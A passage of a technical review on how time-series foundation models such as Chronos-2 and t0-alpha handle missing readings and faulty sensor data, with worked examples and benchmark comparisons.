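Agents can also revise a numerical model's forecast. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.6 adjust Chronos-2's forecasts using the accompanying text. On four datasets they present in detail, the error fell by 6% for US stocks, barely changed for a security series, and rose by 10% for transport and 12% for retail. The input data were unmodified, so the increases came from unnecessary adjustments.

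None of these experiments gives an agent a faulty record. A useful test would give the agent the same jump twice, once as a sensor fault and once as a real change, with a log that records the cause. It would score both the cleaned record and the forecast, since an agent could repair the data correctly and still spoil the forecast.

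## Missing values in time-series foundation models

A prompt to a language model can contain "NaN" in place of a lost reading. A time-series foundation model needs a number at every step, so its software fills each gap with a placeholder and marks it in a validity mask. Even with the mask, missing values can make forecasts worse. In a test by Meyer and colleagues, randomly removing three quarters of the context raised the forecast error of three models, measured by CRPS, by 27 to 56%.

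### From a gap to a patch embedding

Chronos-2 first computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each series from the observed values only. It then rescales each observed value $v_t$:

$$\tilde v_t = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{v_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The inverse hyperbolic sine is almost linear near zero and grows like a logarithm further out, so it reduces the influence of extreme values. The software sets every missing value to 0 and builds a mask that is 1 at observed steps and 0 at missing ones. It cuts the values, the mask and a time index into patches of 16 steps. A small network then turns the 48 numbers in each patch into a vector, the patch embedding, which the transformer processes.

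Suppose the pipe's record lacks hours 4 to 6. The five remaining readings have a mean of 26.4 degrees and a standard deviation of 4.27, and the model receives these two rows along with the time index:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −1.19 | −0.54 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A rescaled value of 0 corresponds to the mean, so only the mask distinguishes a missing reading from a real reading of 26.4 degrees. The order of the steps also matters, because writing zeros into the record before computing the statistics would have lowered the mean to 16.5 degrees and given the five good readings rescaled values between 0.26 and 1.00.

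The gap still affects the forecast because Chronos-2 computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the remaining readings. It uses both to convert each output $\hat z$ back into degrees with $\hat y = \mu + \sigma \sinh(\hat z)$. An output of 0 therefore becomes the mean, which is 26.4 degrees for the remaining readings and 25.5 for the complete record, even though every remaining reading is correct.

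According to *Chronos-2*, the same mask marks missing past values and the future values that the model has to predict. The software sets both to 0, so they differ only in their position in time. During training, the developers leave missing targets out of the loss so that the model does not learn to forecast placeholders.

The t0-alpha model uses the same three inputs with patches of 32 steps. It rescales each reading with the mean and spread of the readings up to that point, again leaving out missing ones. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a model for both text and time series that also computes its statistics from visible values and adds a validity mask.

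None of this helps if software deletes the missing rows before the data reach the model. Chronos-2's time index counts positions in the input, and t0-alpha does not need timestamps. With hours 4 to 6 deleted, the pipe's record becomes 20, 24, 30, 32, 26, and the mask has no zeros. Repeating the last four values of this shortened record gives an MAE of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the seasonal forecast made with the gap marked.

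### Differences between models

*TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) describes a model that does not use placeholders for missing values. TS-ICL, developed at the French electricity company EDF, takes pairs of timestamps and values, and a missing step has no pair. Its network summarises any number of pairs in a fixed number of vectors, and the model can then predict the value at any requested time, inside a gap or in the future.

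Models also differ in how training prepares them for gaps. TiRex introduced contiguous patch masking, which blanks out runs of whole patches during training so that the model has to forecast without them. TiRex-2, Toto 2.0, TimesFM-3 and t0-alpha all use this method. For t0-alpha, the runs are 1 to 16 patches long, or up to 512 steps.

The table compares the models. A dash means that the detail has not been established.

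| Model | Steps per patch | Treatment of missing steps | Training blanks whole patches of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 16 | Excluded from statistics, set to 0, masked | No |
| t0-alpha | 32 | Excluded from running statistics, set to 0, masked | Yes |
| TS-ICL | No patches | Left out of the input | Removes points and segments instead |
| TimesFM-3 | 32 | – | Yes |
| TiRex | – | – | Yes |
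| Toto 2.0 | – | – | Yes |
| Moirai | Varies with sampling frequency | – | – |

Even if a model was trained on blanked patches, its released software may either mask a single missing reading or interpolate it before the model runs. Ebrahim and colleagues report that the TimesFM-3 software masks the padding of short contexts, but it may treat a gap in the middle differently. An operator can check any of these models by forecasting from a record with a marked gap, then from the same record with the gap interpolated. Identical forecasts would suggest that the software interpolates.

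### The t0 experiment

Meyer and colleagues, who developed t0-alpha, tested it against Chronos-2 and TiRex in September 2026. They chose 12 of GIFT-Eval's 97 combinations of dataset and horizon. The 12 datasets cover all seven of the benchmark's domains, and their readings are 15 minutes to a month apart.

Each context had 10, 25, 50 or 75% of its points removed, either at random positions or in contiguous blocks that imitate sensor outages. All three models received the same masks. The table gives each model's CRPS relative to its CRPS on the unmodified context, as a geometric mean over the 12 datasets.

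| Pattern | Model | 10% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered points | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Scattered points | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered points | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

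Before removing any points, Meyer and colleagues checked that their set-up reproduced the published scores of the two rival models. The scores for Chronos-2 matched exactly, and those for TiRex were within 2% on 9 of the 12 datasets. The unmodified contexts in one dataset already had gaps, and those in another, on car-part sales, were intermittent, so the ratios measure the effect of additional gaps.

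Chronos-2 degrades least in seven of the eight settings in Meyer and colleagues' table. TiRex does slightly better in the other, where 10% of the points are missing in blocks, although Meyer and colleagues write that Chronos-2 degrades least at every rate and in both patterns. They were testing their own model, t0-alpha, but this does not seem to have biased the results in its favour, because it has the highest ratio, or ties for it, in six of the eight settings. However, they chose the datasets and the protocol, and they report no confidence intervals.

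Meyer and colleagues attribute part of Chronos-2's lead to how they ran it. Chronos-2 can exchange information between series at the same time step, and they had it forecast all the series in a dataset together, as in its GIFT-Eval submission. When one series is missing a reading, another may still have one for that step. If 75% of the readings go missing independently in each of ten series, all ten are missing at once in only about 6% of steps. The other series can't help when an outage cuts off every channel at once, as a failed data logger would. Meyer and colleagues did not run Chronos-2 on one series at a time, so their results don't establish how much of its lead would remain.

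The averages also depend heavily on one dataset, daily Covid deaths. When 75% of its points were removed at random, the CRPS rose 6.5-fold for t0-alpha, 5.7-fold for TiRex and 4.4-fold for Chronos-2. Without this dataset, the averages of 1.56, 1.50 and 1.27 would fall to about 1.37, 1.33 and 1.13. On high-frequency operational series, the CRPS hardly changed for any model.

The large loss of accuracy on the Covid dataset probably has more to do with gaps in the recent history than with the number of readings left. Meyer and colleagues attribute it to too little remaining history, but when they cut the same dataset's history from 182 points to the latest 64 in a separate test, t0-alpha's CRPS improved by 22%. Randomly removing 75% of the points leaves about 46, which is not many fewer.

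### Why scattered gaps cost more than blocks

Scattered gaps reduced forecast accuracy more than long blocks of missing values did, for all three models and at every rate of missing data. Meyer and colleagues had expected the opposite, because in a smooth series the neighbours of a single missing reading almost determine its value, whereas a long block can remove an entire cycle.

Their explanation is that scattered gaps touch every patch, while blocks leave most patches complete. If each reading is missing with probability $p$, independently of the others, a patch of $P$ steps is complete with probability

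$$(1-p)^P.$$

If 10% of readings are missing independently at random, the expected share of complete patches is $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4%, for t0-alpha's 32-step patches and $0.9^{16}$, or 18.5%, for Chronos-2's 16-step patches. With 25% missing, the shares fall to 0.01% and 1%. If a single block removes 10% of a 1,024-step context instead, it covers 102 steps and touches at most five of t0-alpha's 32 patches, so at least 84% remain complete.

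An incomplete patch is still informative, since a 32-step patch missing 10% of its readings has about 29 left. But the network has to compress the values and placeholders into one vector, and it may have had little training in doing so. Contiguous patch masking trains t0-alpha and TiRex to work without whole patches, while partly empty patches occur mainly where the training data have gaps or padding. This masking can't be the whole explanation, however, because Chronos-2 shows the same pattern without it.

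The results for t0-alpha partly fit the patch explanation. Removing the first 10% of points at random raises its CRPS by 12%, and removing another 15% adds only 6 percentage points, as we would expect if most of the harm came from breaking up complete patches. When the points are removed in blocks, the first 10% adds 3 percentage points and the next 15% adds 12. However, removing more scattered points after almost no complete patches remain still raises CRPS from 1.18 to 1.56 times its original level, so the amount of missing information must matter too.

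Chronos-2's smaller loss at 10% (7%) is consistent with its shorter patches, but joint forecasting could also explain it. To isolate the effect of patches, experimenters could remove the same number of readings from one model's input in two ways, once as whole patches and once as blocks of the same length that straddle patch boundaries. Meyer and colleagues did not make this comparison.

### Chronos-2 without other series

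Le Naour and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on all 100 tasks of fev-bench without letting it use other series or covariates. They removed 30 to 90% of the history and compared the model with their own TS-ICL. The table gives the mean MASE.

| Model | Complete history | 30% missing | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.62 | 2.16 | 2.44 | 2.54 | 3.97 |
| TS-ICL | 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 3.63 |

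Chronos-2 is more accurate than TS-ICL on complete histories, but TS-ICL is more accurate at every level of missing data. When half the history is missing, Chronos-2's error rises by about 50%, compared with 11 to 18% in the t0 experiment. When 70% is missing, its error exceeds that of a seasonal naive forecast made from the complete history (2.48).

The lack of information from other series probably explains part of this difference, as we would expect from Meyer and colleagues' account. The two tests also use different datasets, error measures and types of average. Le Naour and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which is 1.62 for Chronos-2 on complete histories, while the geometric mean is 1.08. A few difficult tasks could therefore account for much of the increase.

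Le Naour and colleagues conclude that patch-based models are sensitive to incomplete histories. Their comparison can't separate the effect of patches from the effect of training, because they trained TS-ICL to fill in single points and longer segments, while Chronos-2 had no such imputation task. A patch-based model trained on the same task might lose much less accuracy. TS-ICL is also about four times slower than Chronos-2 in their forecasting tests.

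### Gaps just before the forecast

If a sensor is still down when the forecast begins, the model has to predict further past the last reading than the requested horizon. After a 24-hour outage, a forecast for one hour from now is 25 hours past the last reading.

The gap can also hide a real change. Suppose someone turns up the boiler in hour 7, making the pipe 3 degrees hotter, and the true temperatures in hours 9 to 12 are 25, 28, 34 and 31. A seasonal forecast that uses the readings from hours 7 and 8 has an MAE of 2.5. If those two readings are missing and the forecast uses values from the previous cycle instead, its MAE is 4.0.

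Meyer and colleagues call the same structure "lead time" and give the example of a clothing buyer who orders winter stock in spring. They suggest blanking the steps between the last observation and the first one to be forecast. t0-alpha can cover a lead time of up to 992 steps in a single pass, although it was trained with at most 512 steps blanked. They did not measure how accurate such forecasts are.

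Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much old data increases forecast error. t0-alpha forecast 3,072 steps on 138 series with several readings per hour. Its CRPS was 0.54 times as high when it received the true readings every 32 steps as when it received them every 1,024 steps, so forecasting from the older data almost doubled the error. For a forecast of the next few hours, a short outage at the end of the record may do more harm than a much longer outage months earlier.

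### Gaps that depend on the missing value

In the t0 experiment, whether a point is missing does not depend on its value. Real sensors may fail when a reading is unusually high or low, for example because it falls outside the instrument's range. The remaining readings are then a biased sample.

Suppose the pipe's sensor records nothing above 28 degrees. It misses the peaks in hours 3 and 7, and the record becomes 20, 24, –, 26, 21, 25, –, 26. The observed mean falls from 25.5 to 23.7, which lowers every forecast that the software converts back with this mean. The previous cycle can't supply the peak for hour 7 because its own peak, in hour 3, is also missing. If interpolation fills hour 7 with 25.5, the seasonal forecast is 5.5 degrees too low at hour 11 and has an MAE of 2.1. If the sensor had missed hours 2 and 5, the previous cycle could have supplied the one missing value the forecast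 needs, and the MAE would have been 1.3.

The mask shows a gap every four hours, and an engineer who knew the sensor's limit could infer that the missing readings were high. A zero-shot model could infer this only if it had learned in pretraining to associate such gaps with high values. Training on the plant's own data wouldn't necessarily help, because the same peaks are missing there.

TS-Fault deletes readings more often in volatile stretches, which is one way gaps can depend on the data. But the faults also alter the remaining readings, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the gaps. A clean test would remove the highest 10% of readings from a complete record and compare the resulting loss with the loss from removing a random 10%.

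Information about the cause of a gap might improve a model's forecast. *Chronos-2* includes an example in which a shop's sales fall to zero because the shop is closed. Without covariates, the model's forecast was very uncertain, but with a covariate showing when the shop was open, the forecast accounted for the closure and the reopening. The zeros in that example are real sales figures rather than missing values, so the example only suggests that a covariate marking out-of-range readings could help when forecasting sensor data.

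### Filling gaps before forecasting

An operator can fill gaps with estimated values (imputation) before passing the series to the model. This works with any forecaster and gives a patch-based model complete patches. However, the input no longer shows which values were missing, and smooth estimates can make the series look less variable than it is, which can make the prediction intervals too narrow.

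Forecast accuracy depends on how well the imputation method suits the gap. When the pipe's readings for hours 4 to 6 are missing, linear interpolation draws a straight line from 30 to 32 degrees and misses the low part of the cycle. The seasonal forecast from that record has an MAE of 4.6. Filling the gap from the previous cycle instead reduces the MAE to 1.5. If only hour 6 is missing, interpolation gives an MAE of 1.4.

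Foundation models can also impute missing values. Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?*, tested two models, TabPFN-TS and MoTM, on about 1.3 million windows from 33 datasets without retraining them. For single series on the same benchmark, *TS-ICL* reports errors 17% below those of the strongest rival it names. The rivals in that comparison were far more accurate than linear interpolation or repeating the last value. The tests covered four-week windows with 50% or 70% of points missing, or with two or four gaps of one day each.

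These benchmarks compare the estimates with the removed values, so they don't measure whether imputation improves a later forecast. The t0 results suggest that it might help when gaps are scattered, since t0-alpha's CRPS rises by 12% when only 10% of points are missing, and interpolation can often recover isolated readings accurately. For long gaps, the estimates are less reliable and most patches remain complete, so there is more reason to leave the gap marked as missing. Meyer and colleagues' protocol could test this with one more run that uses the same masks but fills the missing points before forecasting.

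In Chronos-2, it is difficult to fill a gap with an estimate and also mark it as missing, because the software replaces every value marked as missing with 0 and would discard the estimate. An operator could instead pass the filled series as ordinary data and supply the original mask as a covariate, but whether the model would then give the estimates less weight is untested.

A simpler option is to discard everything before the last gap, if the remaining stretch is long enough. When Meyer and colleagues limited t0-alpha to the latest 64 points, its forecast error (CRPS) rose by 3.7% on series with daily or less frequent readings, but by 42% on hourly series. With 64 points, a daily series still covers nine weekly cycles, while an hourly series covers fewer than three daily cycles.

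## Wrong values in time-series foundation models

A validity mask marks missing readings, but it doesn't help when a reading is present and wrong. If a sensor drifts, spikes or freezes, the model processes its readings as ordinary data. The software also uses the mean and spread of these readings to convert the network's output back into degrees or kilowatts, so a fault can shift the forecast even if the network handles the corrupted pattern perfectly.

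### How a drifting sensor shifts the forecast

Instance normalisation rescales each context with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reverses the rescaling at the end. Leaving out the inverse hyperbolic sine that Chronos-2 and t0-alpha also apply, the two steps are

$$z_t = \frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat y_{T+h} = \mu + \sigma\,\hat z_h .$$

Suppose the pipe's sensor drifts upwards by one degree every two hours, starting in hour 3. It records 20, 24, 31, 27, 23, 27, 35 and 29. The mean rises from 25.5 to 27.0 degrees, and the standard deviation rises from 3.81 to 4.44. In rescaled units, a perfect forecast from the clean record would be −0.92, −0.13, 1.44 and 0.66. The table shows what happens if the network still outputs these numbers, and what happens if the model continues the drift.

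| Forecast | Hour 9 | Hour 10 | Hour 11 | Hour 12 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True temperatures | 22 | 25 | 31 | 28 | – |
| Perfect output, clean mean and spread | 22 | 25 | 31 | 28 | 0.0 |
| Perfect output, drifted mean and spread | 22.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| Drift continued into the future | 26 | 29 | 36 | 33 | 4.5 |

The corrupted mean and spread alone cause an error of 1.7 degrees and widen the gaps between the forecast's quantiles by 17%. The network's own response adds to these effects. The drifted record looks like a cycle on a rising trend, and a model that extends the trend makes larger errors the further ahead it forecasts.

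The 20-degree spike in hour 7, by contrast, raises the pipe's mean from 25.5 to 28.0 and its standard deviation from 3.81 to 9.53. The inverse hyperbolic sine limits how extreme the spike is in the network's input, but the software computes the mean and standard deviation before that step, so both still include the full spike. A longer context reduces the effect of a spike, but not of an offset that lasts for the whole context. In a 96-hour context, the strongest spike in SensorFault-Bench, 7.5 standard deviations high, would raise the mean by only 0.08 standard deviations and the standard deviation by about 26%.

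t0-alpha rescales its input with running statistics, so a spike in hour 7 does not change the rescaled values for hours 1 to 6. But as Meyer and colleagues describe, the software converts the output back using the mean and spread at the end of the context, and the spike affects both.

### Constant offsets pass through in full

The effect is exact when a sensor reads too high by the same amount $\delta$ throughout the context. The mean rises by $\delta$ and the spread stays the same, so the rescaled readings are

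$$\frac{(x_t+\delta)-(\mu+\delta)}{\sigma} = \frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The network receives the same input as it would from a healthy sensor, and the final step adds the offset $\delta$ to every forecast value. Better pretraining can't prevent this, because the offset isn't in the network's input. Healthy neighbouring sensors don't help either if the software has already removed each channel's level. Similarly, if a sensor halves every swing, the forecast's swings are also halved.

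The results in SensorFault-Bench allow a check of this reasoning. On the wind-turbine task, the benchmark adds an offset of $0.75s$ standard deviations at severity $s$ to $k(s)$ of the 65 channels. If the offset passes through in full whenever it affects the power sensor, the mean squared error should rise on average by

$$0.75^2\int_0^1 s^2\,\frac{k(s)}{65}\,ds \approx 0.071 .$$

We calculated the predictions in the table from the benchmark's published settings and each model's error on clean data. If a model already tends to forecast too high or too low, its result will deviate from the prediction in one direction. Windmann and colleagues also ran the test with the offset subtracted, so averaging the two runs cancels that deviation.

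| Forecaster | Clean MSE | Predicted degradation ratio | Measured, offset added | Measured, offset subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 1.176 | 1.160 | 1.192 |
| PatchTST | 0.354 | 1.200 | 1.202 | 1.197 |
| GRU | 0.346 | 1.204 | 1.064 | 1.065 |

Chronos-2 and PatchTST both normalise each context, and their measured ratios average 1.176 and 1.200, as predicted. The GRU's error rises by only about a third of the predicted amount. Its inputs are scaled with fixed statistics from the training data, so an unusual level remains visible, and it can compare the power reading with the turbine's other channels.

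The same calculation gives 1.117 for Chronos-2 on Traffic and 1.144 on ETTh1. Its highest measured ratios among the four value faults on those datasets are 1.117 and 1.146. Normalisation is therefore enough to explain Chronos-2's loss of accuracy for constant offsets of this size. Normalisation also helps when the level has really changed, because the forecast then moves to the new level at once.

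### Linear, copying and recurrent forecasters

A linear forecaster adds up the readings with fixed weights:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = b_h+\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{h,t}\,x_t .$$

An offset of $\delta$ throughout the context changes the forecast by $\delta$ times the sum of the weights. If the weights sum to 1, the forecast shifts by the full offset, and if they sum to 0.5, it shifts by half. This change has no upper limit, so a fault ten times as large does ten times the damage, or a hundred times as much measured by squared error.

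The last-value forecast repeats the final reading, including all of its noise. For the turbine, the calculation used for offsets predicts that noise will multiply this forecast's error by 1.323, and Windmann and colleagues measured 1.320. Noise raises Chronos-2's error by at most 16%, the increase caused by drift, its worst fault on the turbine. Chronos-2 therefore avoids at least about half of the squared error that noise adds to the last-value forecast. A model that combines many readings can average out independent errors, but averaging can't remove an offset that all the readings share.

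A conventional GRU limits the damage in another way. It summarises the context in a hidden state, which it updates at each step by mixing the old state with a new candidate:

$$h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1}+u_t\odot\tanh(\cdot).$$

The update gate $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the hyperbolic tangent between −1 and 1. If the state starts at zero, no entry can therefore leave the range from −1 to 1. A linear output layer with weights $w_j$ and constant $b$ then gives a bounded forecast:

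$$|\hat y-b| \le \sum_j |w_j| .$$

Suppose a trained GRU can only output pipe temperatures between 18 and 34 degrees. Its forecasts for the next four hours can miss the true values by at most 13 degrees, whether the sensor reading spikes by 20 degrees or by 2,000. But if the pipe really heated up to 60 degrees, the GRU would still forecast at most 34. An LSTM's forecasts are limited in the same way.

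Instance normalisation removes this ceiling because it multiplies the bounded output by the context's spread and adds the context's mean. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't give a recurrent foundation model such as TiRex-2 this protection. Windmann and colleagues suggest that corrupted window statistics may explain why adding instance normalisation made other forecasters more sensitive to lasting faults.

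### Chronos-2 in SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues tested only one foundation model, Chronos-2, and ran it zero-shot. The table lists its results on the four benchmark tasks and on three more ETTh1 tasks, which they used to separate the effect of the number of targets from the effect of the horizon. The last column ranks Chronos-2 among seven forecasters by worst-scenario degradation, where 1 is the least degradation.

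| Task | Horizon, hours | Clean MSE | Worst-scenario MSE | Degradation | Worst fault | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, pollution only | 6 | 0.349 | 0.429 | 1.230 | Stuck sensor | 2 |
| Turbine, power only | 6 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 1.160 | Drift | 2 |
| ETTh1, oil temperature only | 6 | 0.019 | 0.112 | 5.971 | Attenuation | 2 |
| ETTh1, oil temperature only | 96 | 0.119 | 0.200 | 1.689 | Attenuation | 2 |
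| ETTh1, all 7 channels | 6 | 0.263 | 0.379 | 1.443 | Stuck sensor | 6 |
| ETTh1, all 7 channels | 96 | 0.496 | 0.718 | 1.448 | Stuck sensor | 7 |
| Traffic, all 862 channels | 96 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.911 | Stuck sensor | 7 |

On clean data, Chronos-2 has little advantage over the last-value forecast in the first two tasks. The last-value forecast's MSE is 0.353 on the pollution data and 0.389 on the turbine data, compared with 0.281 and 0.336 for the best trained models. The short context may be part of the reason. Four days of hourly data fill only six of Chronos-2's patches and don't cover a weekly cycle. The trained models can learn such patterns from years of earlier data, but a zero-shot model can't. Cutting t0-alpha's context to 64 points raised its error by 42% on hourly series. Chronos-2 might therefore do better with a longer history, both on clean data and under faults that affect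 only part of that history.

Chronos-2 ranks second in relative robustness on every task with a single target, but last or second-last when every channel is a target. Windmann and colleagues conclude that Chronos-2 has either high clean error or low robustness on each dataset. This is true of the four benchmark tasks but not of the oil-temperature tasks. Over 96 hours, Chronos-2's clean error is within 16% of the best model's, and only the GRU loses less accuracy in relative terms.

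The type of series probably explains this reversal better than the number of targets. Oil temperature changes slowly, so a sensor stuck at its last value stays roughly right for hours. Noise or an offset, however, is large compared with the tiny error on clean data. These two faults harm all seven forecasters on that series, and over six hours even the GRU's error rises 5.6-fold. Road traffic and electrical load have strong daily cycles, which a stuck sensor hides. Chronos-2 is particularly vulnerable to this fault.

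If a sensor sticks for the whole context, a model that normalises its input gets almost no usable information from the readings. Suppose the pipe's sensor reports 20 degrees for all eight hours. The mean is 20 and the spread is zero, so every rescaled reading is zero. The natural forecast is a flat line at 20, which has an MSE of 53.5. A model that had learned the pipe's usual mean of 26 degrees could forecast that instead, with an MSE of 11.5. More generally, if a sensor sticks at a random point in its cycle and the stuck value is unrelated to future values, repeating it has an expected squared error of twice the series' variance, while forecasting the long-run mean has an expected squared error equal to the variance.

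The average for Traffic understates the damage to individual sensors because, at an average severity, only a quarter of the road sensors are stuck. If the forecasts for the other sensors are unaffected, the published figures imply that the error for a stuck sensor is four to five times the clean error.

Windmann and colleagues offer a similar explanation. A constant stretch contains no sign of a fault and removes the variation that shows how the series has been behaving, so a zero-shot model has only the rest of the context to tell a failed sensor from a stable process. They add that their averages don't isolate this mechanism. Normalisation can't be the whole cause, because PatchTST also normalises each context, yet its worst-scenario MSE on Traffic is about a third lower than Chronos-2's. PatchTST was trained on the same roads, which seems to help.

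The gap between the models also depends on how often the tests include long faults. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, lowering the average severity from one half to one third, Chronos-2's degradation on Traffic fell from 1.911 to 1.382, close to PatchTST's 1.378. On ETTh1 it fell from 1.448 to 1.209, compared with 1.200 for the seasonal naive forecast. Chronos-2 still ranked last on both datasets, but narrowly. Much of its poor performance therefore comes from tests in which sensors are stuck for most of the context.

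In all seven tasks, Chronos-2 also keeps a lower MSE under its worst fault than the naive forecast has under its own.

### Why Chronos-2 handles marked gaps better

These results seem to conflict with the t0 experiment, where Chronos-2 handled missing data better than t0-alpha and TiRex. The main difference is that the t0 experiment marked its gaps, whereas Windmann and colleagues filled theirs and passed no mask. Both of their availability faults therefore reached the model as flat stretches of apparently valid data.

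Filling a gap also distorts the normalisation statistics more than marking it as missing. Marking the pipe's readings for hours 4 to 6 as missing moves the mean from 25.5 to 26.4 degrees, while filling them with the last valid reading of 30 degrees moves it to 27.75. The filled values also form a false plateau, which the network may treat as a real pattern.

Averages reported by Windmann and colleagues imply that filled gaps raise Chronos-2's MSE on Traffic by at least a third, or about 15% in root mean squared error. They don't list the exact figure, but the model's mean degradation over the eight faults is 1.293. The stuck sensor contributes 1.911 to the total, the four value faults at most 1.117 each, and the two timing faults at most 1.317 each, which leaves at least 1.33 for the gap. These gaps cover a quarter of the context on average. In the t0 experiment, removing a quarter of the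 context in marked blocks raised Chronos-2's CRPS by only 6%.

We can't attribute this whole difference to the mask, because the t0 experiment also used other datasets and usually longer contexts, and the joint forecasts could draw on other series. A mask alone doesn't guarantee good results, since Chronos-2's error rose by about half when Le Naour and colleagues removed half the history and gave it no other series. The two benchmarks also compare Chronos-2 with different models. It can lose less accuracy than two other foundation models and still lose more than a model trained on the dataset.

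Windmann and colleagues suggest giving Chronos-2 an explicit fault mask and measuring how much accuracy it recovers. Rerunning their gap test with the lost readings marked as missing would test this while keeping the data, context and error measure the same. For stuck sensors, the result would also depend on how many stuck readings a fault detector found and how many valid ones it removed.

### Foundation and recurrent models under extreme faults

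In TS-Fault, Zhao and colleagues tested earlier generations of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, which ranked 2nd, 11th and 13th of 21 forecasters on clean data. The models did well under the two kinds of observation fault, with performance falling by 8% and 1% for TimesFM, 3% and 0% for Chronos, and 2% and 0% for Moirai. These faults affect a short stretch of a 336-step context, so they barely change its mean and spread.

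The results under the two mechanism faults are very different. The table gives the median percentage increase in MSE for each, the mean degradation ratio over all four fault modes, and the factor by which fault-time error grows from the mildest difficulty level to the most severe.

| Forecaster | Loss, regime fault (%) | Loss, cascading fault (%) | Mean degradation ratio | Growth, mildest to most severe |
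|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 87,200 | 10,200 | 555 | 27.9 |
| Chronos | 69,000 | 5,800 | 512 | 25.5 |
| Moirai | 45,800 | 4,900 | 366 | 25.7 |
| PatchTST | 37,300 | 2,900 | 263 | 24.2 |
| Last value | 27,400 | 2,100 | 106 | 23.2 |
| DLinear | 25,400 | 1,800 | 197 | 23.5 |
| N-BEATS | 15,300 | 465 | 54.6 | 20.1 |
| TCN | 900 | 57 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| GRU | 26 | 23 | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| LSTM | 9 | 8 | 1.07 | 1.0 |

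The target stays fixed, so any model that follows the altered record scores worse. This leaves open why the foundation models follow it so closely while the recurrent models hardly follow it at all.

One explanation is the learned prior, meaning the expectations about how series continue that a foundation model acquires in pretraining. A model pretrained on many series with lasting trends and level changes might mistake a false trend for a real one and extend it. However, a learned prior isn't necessary for errors nearly this large. The last-value forecast, which has no learned parameters and simply copies the displaced final reading, has a mean fault-time MSE of 129.5, compared with 162.7 for TimesFM and 153.1 for Moirai.

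The errors correlate better with whether a model uses instance normalisation. In their usual implementations, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeXer, TimeMixer, TimesNet and the Nonstationary Transformer all normalise each context in this way, and their fault-time MSEs range from 53 to 90. N-BEATS, Autoformer and FEDformer usually don't, and theirs range from 21 to 25. DLinear is an exception, with an MSE of 67 without instance normalisation. A linear model can follow an extreme input without rescaling because its output is unbounded. The badly affected models can all produce forecasts that move as far as their inputs do, and instance normalisation is one way of allowing this.

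Pretraining may still contribute to the error. TimesFM's fault-time MSE is almost twice PatchTST's (86.6), although both models rescale their inputs. It is also 26% higher than the last-value forecast's, so copying the displaced level can't explain all of TimesFM's error. PatchTST has learned from earlier data that these series tend to return to their usual cycles, whereas TimesFM has to allow for lasting trends because some of the series it is used on have them. But the two models also differ in size, architecture and training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

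Experimenters could test the two explanations because they have the clean context. They could give the network the corrupted readings, rescaled as usual, but convert its output back into the original units with the clean mean and spread. If the error fell to nearly its value on clean data, the corrupted statistics would be the main cause of the error. A large remaining error would come from the network's response to the altered pattern. A useful control would be the same architecture trained only on the test dataset. An untrained version wouldn't help, since its forecasts would be poor with either set of statistics.

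As the last column of the table shows, the recurrent models, LSTM and GRU, have about the same error at the most severe level as at the mildest, while the last-value forecast's error grows 23-fold. A forecaster behaves this way once its activations have reached their limits, because a larger fault then can't change its output any further. The error of the TCN, a convolutional network, grows eightfold.

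Recurrent models might also look robust because they make little use of the context, so corrupting it does little harm to their forecasts. The ETTh1 results of Windmann and colleagues provide some evidence for this. The GRU's worst-scenario degradation is only 1.064, but its clean MSE is 0.664, worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.634 and much worse than PatchTST's 0.431. Zhao and colleagues report a clean MSE of 0.733 for the LSTM and 0.680 for the GRU, behind most of the other neural models. Their results don't include a constant forecast at the training mean, which would show how much of this accuracy comes from the context.

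But insensitivity can't explain all the results. On the Beijing pollution data, the GRU has the lowest clean MSE of the seven forecasters (0.281) and the lowest worst-scenario MSE (0.352). On the turbine data, its clean error is within 3% of the best, and its worst-scenario degradation is the lowest. The GRU clearly uses its input in these tasks, yet tolerates moderate faults. Both tasks have a six-hour horizon, while ETTh1 and TS-Fault use 96 steps, where a small recurrent network may fall back on typical values.

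The recurrent models' ratios of about 1.1 therefore don't show that they can recognise faults. Their forecasts couldn't follow a change of extreme severity, so they would score just as well when a sensor was broken but fail badly if the same change were real. An operator whose process stays within known limits could give a foundation model similar protection by rejecting impossible readings before they reach it. This check would miss a stuck sensor or a moderate drift, since both produce plausible values.

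Neither benchmark tested TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 or Toto 2.0. The argument about constant offsets applies to any model that normalises each context by its own mean, including newer ones. The TS-Fault ratios depend much more on the particular model, and Zhao and colleagues' results for the first generations of TimesFM and Chronos are weak evidence of how far their successors would follow a false trend.

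### Covariates at the wrong time

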